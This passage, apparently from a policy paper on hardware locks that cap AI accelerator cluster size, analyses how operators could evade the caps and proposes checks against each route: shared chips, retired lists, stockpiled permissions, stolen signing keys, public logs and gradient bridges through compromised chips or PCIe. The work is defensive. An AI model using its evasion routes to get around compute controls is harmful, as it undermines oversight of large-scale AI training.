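Some operators may neither admit inspectors nor return parts. The signer could still approve their repairs if it assumed that every removed chip was working and counted it against a limit on the operator's total number of accelerators. Keeping its site closed would therefore reduce the number of accelerators the operator could run. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, an operator with a limit of 64,000 could run only about 53,300 if it wanted to replace every failure for four years, because failed chips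 would eventually take up the rest of the limit.

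## How valid permissions could add up to an oversized cluster

Swapping one chip for another never enlarges a group, however often the operator does it, because each permission removes one name from the group's list and adds one. A list of 64 names stays at 64. A cluster can exceed the cap only if a chip works in two groups at once, chips keep using a list that the signer has retired, or the signer approves a list that is too long.

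Each chip already counts the entries in a list and refuses any list over the cap, so a careless signer can't enlarge a group unless it can also raise the cap.

### A chip in two groups

Suppose a signer puts the same spare chip on the lists of two groups of 64, and the spare can hold both lists. The spare could then open fast links to the other 63 chips in each group, connecting 64 + 64 − 1 = 127 chips. A chain of ten such groups, each sharing one chip with the next, would connect 631.

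One shared chip could be enough to carry all the traffic between two such groups. In the DeepSeek example, each group would first average its own gradients. The shared chip would then receive 1.34 terabytes from each group and send the combined result back to both. On an H100, with 450 GB/s in each direction, this would take about six seconds, which fits within the ten-second training step.

Storing only one current list per chip prevents an oversized cluster, as long as chips also compare whole lists before opening a link. If they checked only for each other's keys, two chips named on the same two lists could each store a different one and still link, connecting 126 chips in total.

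The signer's register of current groups is a second safeguard, in case somebody has compromised the spare. The register has to include chips that other signers handle. If the United States and China kept separate registers, both could approve the same spare in good faith. To prevent this, they would need to share a register or have the manufacturer permanently assign each chip to one signer.

### One group becomes two

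An operator could also falsely report half a group as dead. Suppose it reports 32 of 64 chips, and the signer approves 32 replacements. The replacements and the remaining 32 chips form a full group on version 8 of the list. The 32 chips reported dead still hold version 7 and can work together as a cluster.

To turn these 32 chips into a second full group, the operator needs another permission, so it could send the signer a second request that starts from version 7 and reports the opposite half as dead. The 32 chips would truthfully attest that they hold version 7, and a signer that considered only that request might approve it. The operator would then have two groups of 64, even though each request would show only one.

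The signer can prevent this by approving only one successor to each list. To do that, it needs a record of the group's latest list and the chips it has already marked as dead. If several bodies can sign, they all need the same record.

Neither of the two groups exceeds the cap, so the operator gains hidden chips rather than a larger cluster. But a retired list can enlarge a cluster if chips check only whether each other's keys are on their lists. Suppose one of the 32 genuine survivors never installs version 8. It still accepts the "dead" chips, and the other survivors still accept it because its key is on both lists. That chip would join the 32 "dead" chips, 32 survivors and 32 replacements into a cluster of 96. Having chips compare their whole lists prevents this too.

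The operator might prefer to report the 32 failures one at a time, which would look less suspicious. This wouldn't work if the signer waited for all 64 chips to confirm each new list, because chips removed at different times would hold different versions of the list and could not connect to one another. They could form a cluster no larger than the number removed under a single permission. The signer could therefore limit each permission to eight chips reported as dead, enough for one GPU board, and send an inspector before approving more. An honest operator would lose about three chips a year from each group, so it would rarely need the inspector except after an accident such as a coolant leak.

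| Problem | Result with groups of 64 | Check that stops it | What the check needs to know about other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip holds the lists of two groups | 127 connected chips | Each chip stores one list | Nothing |
| The signer puts one spare on two lists | Two groups count the same chip | The signer's register | The current group of every chip |
| One survivor keeps the old list, and chips check only keys | 96 connected chips | Chips compare whole lists | Nothing |
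| Each half of a group gets 32 replacements | Two groups of 64 | The signer approves one successor per list | Which chips it has already recorded as dead or in use |
| The signer approves an overlong list | As many chips as the list names | Each chip counts the entries | Nothing |

### Stockpiled permissions

Pre-issued permissions weaken the rule of one successor per list, because the operator can use them without contacting the signer. With two permissions in reserve, an operator could split a group of 64 working chips in half and use both permissions in each half. This would produce two clusters of 34, for a total of 68 working chips. Splitting the group into more pieces would add more chips.

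The chips could prevent this by voting. A pre-issued permission would take effect only if more than half the chips on the current list signed the change, and each chip would sign only one change per version. In a group of 64, any two majorities of 33 chips share at least two members, so the two halves could not both get approval. Voting requires no information from outside the group, but a group that had lost half its chips would have to apply to the signer.

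Even then, an operator could use its permissions to report working chips as dead. The number of changes it can make between two audits has a simple limit:

changes between audits ≤ groups × permissions per group

In the example fleet, two permissions for each of 1,000 groups allow 2,000 changes. If every failure report were false, the operator would have 2,000 working chips that the signer believed were dead, enough for 31 groups.

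The authority can work backward from the number of missing chips it will tolerate. If that number is H, the fleet has G groups, and each permission releases b chips, the number of permissions per group, s, has to satisfy:

s ≤ H ÷ (G × b)

If H is 64 and each permission releases one chip, the 1,000 groups can share only 64 permissions, or about one for every 16 groups. A fixed allowance for each group therefore can't meet a strict limit. A fleet-wide limit can, but it also has to cover real failures, which average 8.8 a day. The table shows how often audits would be needed if the limit were set three standard deviations above the expected number of failures.

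| Missing chips the authority will tolerate | Fleet-wide limit on replacements | Longest time between audits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 5 days |
| 300 | 300 | 29 days |
| 640 | 640 | 65 days |

If each permission releases an eight-GPU board, the limit in the last row falls to 80 and the interval to less than a week. These are worst cases, in which the operator repairs none of its real failures. An operator that used 263 of its 300 monthly permissions for real failures could hide only 37 chips.

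Unused permissions should expire at each audit. Otherwise, if the signer issued 2,000 a month and the operator needed 263, the operator would have more than 20,000 left over after a year, enough to report almost a third of the fleet as dead.

South Africa's prepaid electricity system shows how hard it can be to clean up a stockpile. Customers of Eskom, the state power company, buy a 20-digit token and enter it into a meter, which checks it before supplying power. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) reports that in December 2024, Eskom disclosed that someone had breached its central vending system and generated illegal tokens in bulk. Eskom suspected that its own staff had helped. Its meters had since switched to new keys, but Eskom did not know how many illegal tokens would still work, so it couldn't reliably estimate its possible losses.

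Eskom had introduced the central system in 2008 because people were using lost or stolen offline machines to sell tokens. A sealed signing device in a data center carries a similar risk, and moving signing to a central office does not remove it. By July 2025 Eskom had suspended employees implicated in the breach and was buying a replacement system, according to SAnews' *Eskom strengthens system against fraudulent tokens generation* (2025).

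### A dishonest signer or a stolen key

A dishonest signer, or someone who stole its key, could approve false replacements and put chips from the "dead" list into new groups. Raising the cap should require a separate key, so that each of these groups would still have at most 64 members. Threshold signatures make collusion and theft harder, but they can still fail if enough key holders collude or share a security flaw.

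A key can remain dangerous for a long time, as Microsoft's experience in 2023 shows. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to enter email accounts at 22 organizations. One account belonged to the US commerce secretary, whose department runs export controls.

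Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it changed such keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium service. When the board published its findings in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

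A planned retirement date for a signing key is of little use unless the chips enforce it. Each key could carry an expiry date, after which chips would refuse any new permission signed with it. Groups would keep working with their existing lists, so a late replacement key would delay repairs but not stop the data center.

Without such a date, replacing a stolen key depends partly on the operator. The chips need an update that names the new key, and an operator that benefits from the theft has no reason to install it. Even with the periodic licenses that Petrie and Aarne propose, a chip could run without the update until its license ran out, which might take three months. An expiring signing key limits the damage from a theft without giving the signer the power to shut down chips.

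The signers would still have to agree on each new key. For rule updates, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every approver to accept a new version but letting a majority extend the old one. Doing the same for keys would prevent one government from stopping all repairs by refusing to approve the next key. But a majority should not be able to extend a stolen key, since that would also help the thief.

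The leak of the master key for HDCP, which protects video on the cable between a player and a television, was worse because the key could create new identities. HDCP's central authority used this secret key to compute the private key for every licensed device. In September 2010, somebody posted what appeared to be the master key online. Anyone who had it could make valid keys for unlicensed devices, which other devices could not tell from licensed ones, according to *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Intel confirmed that the key was real and said it would use its legal options against unauthorized hardware, as reported in Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

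HDCP was fragile even before the leak. Researchers had shown in 2001 how to reconstruct the master key from a modest number of device keys, according to Princeton CITP. Changing the master key would have meant giving new keys to every existing player and television.

Locked groups can avoid this weakness if each chip generates its own private key, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend for this kind of security component. A thief who stole the signer's key could then approve false lists but could not impersonate existing chips. A thief who stole the chipmaker's key could still certify devices that had no lock.

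### A public log of permissions

A public log could expose permissions that a signer or a thief wants to keep secret. It would be append-only, so its keeper could add entries but not change or delete old ones undetected. The keeper would regularly publish a short fingerprint computed from all the entries. Anyone who had saved an earlier fingerprint could check that the older entries were still there and unchanged.

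The web already has logs like this. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for websites. In 2011, hackers used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs run by several independent parties. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have recorded it. Chips could likewise require receipts from any two of several logs, so no single log keeper could block a repair.

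Problems can go unnoticed even when the web logs record them publicly. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes 12 certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 for an internet address that Cloudflare uses. Fina apparently issued them as tests, and the logs recorded them. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and sells monitoring to others, but it overlooked the certificates for more than 18 months. It began investigating only after Zhang (2025), in *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020*, reported them on a public mailing list.

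Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It blamed its own alerts, which did not cover certificates for numerical addresses and were too noisy for staff to review. It also considered the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this service don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out.

Permissions would be easier to monitor than web certificates. Ten fleets like the example would produce about 32,000 permissions a year, and software could check each one for lists over the cap, chips in two current groups and lists with two successors. The main difficulty is finding someone with a reason to look. Website owners want to find false certificates for their own sites, but an operator benefits from a false permission, so other governments, rival companies or inspectors would have to watch the log.

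A forged permission might show up in the log only after the chips had installed the new list. A signer without the power to cancel lists could still refuse to authorize repairs for any group whose current list was missing from the log or relied on a forged permission. The group would keep running but shrink as its chips failed.

Some abuse would not show up in the log. If a dishonest signer approves a replacement for a chip it knows is working, the entry looks the same as one for an honest repair, and only a check of the old chip can expose it. The log would show that a disconnected site had received pre-issued permissions, but not how the site had used them. And if a signer and two log keepers worked together, they could give the chips valid receipts for an entry they never published.

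### What the log would reveal

Operators could reasonably object that a log would expose the size and location of their clusters. O'Gara and colleagues warn more broadly that hardware reporting could leak trade secrets or military information, and that fear of leaks could push developers to race harder. At a 5 percent failure rate, about 96 percent of groups need at least one repair in a year. If every permission listed all the chips in its group, the log would within a year show nearly all the chips in the fleet and their locations.

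The objection is weaker for large commercial sites, whose buildings and power lines are hard to hide. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for secret data centers in satellite images anyway. But those images don't show how many accelerators are inside, which generation they belong to or how often they fail, and military operators would have the most to lose if these details were revealed.

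Encryption would protect most of this information. The public log could contain only a fingerprint of each permission, while inspectors and the other signers received a key to the full text. Outsiders could still confirm that nobody had deleted or changed an entry. Publishing entries in batches of a fixed size, with dummy entries to fill the gaps, would hide when permissions were issued, which outsiders could otherwise learn. However, only the key holders could check the permissions themselves, so the system would work only if the key holders included governments with opposing interests.

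Delaying publication would protect less. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access to logs of AI workloads after a set delay, so that developers worry less about exposing their newest methods. Publishing permissions a year late would hide a recent expansion, but most data centers would still be at the same address when the log came out. The delay would also give a thief or dishonest signer an extra year before outsiders could notice.

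The best compromise is probably to publish fingerprints immediately, give inspectors the encrypted details at the same time, and later release a version without names or addresses. Operators have good reason to keep locations private, but no good reason to leave permissions out of the log.

### Bridges between groups

An operator could also join groups without misusing any permission. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. One altered chip in each of two groups would be enough to connect all 128 chips. The lists, version numbers and log entries would still be correct, because the altered chips would bypass the rule against outside partners.

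Bridges make cheating much cheaper. To join 100 groups containing 6,400 chips in total, an operator might need to compromise only 100 chips. If each chip needed its own operating license, the operator would have to defeat the controls on all 6,400. Even a method of tampering that is expensive per chip could therefore be worthwhile.

Re-pairing could make bridges easier to build, because an operator could use a single replacement in each group to bring in a chip whose design has a known flaw. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a variety of chip designs would limit the damage from any one flaw, but mixing designs within a group would have the opposite effect, since a bridge needs only one vulnerable chip in each group. The signer should therefore accept a spare only if it is at least as secure as the chips already in the group.

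Data might also leave the group through the PCIe connection between each accelerator and its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to be slower than direct links and suggest adding delay to discourage its use. But an H100's PCIe connection carries up to 128 GB/s, counting both directions. If 64 chips divided the DeepSeek gradients among them, they could send their shares in under a second, provided the network beyond the hosts was fast enough. A lock therefore has to limit every connection out of the group, including PCIe.

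Inspectors could look for fast cables between groups and check a random sample of chips for tampering. If an operator had joined all of the example fleet's 1,000 groups by altering one chip in each, about 190 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming an inspector always recognizes one. If the operator had joined only 100 groups this way, inspectors would need about 1,900 checks. To have the same chance of detecting a single joined pair, they would have to check about 50,000 of the fleet's 64,000 chips. Random checks can deter an operator from building a very large cluster, but they are unlikely to find one that is only twice the cap.
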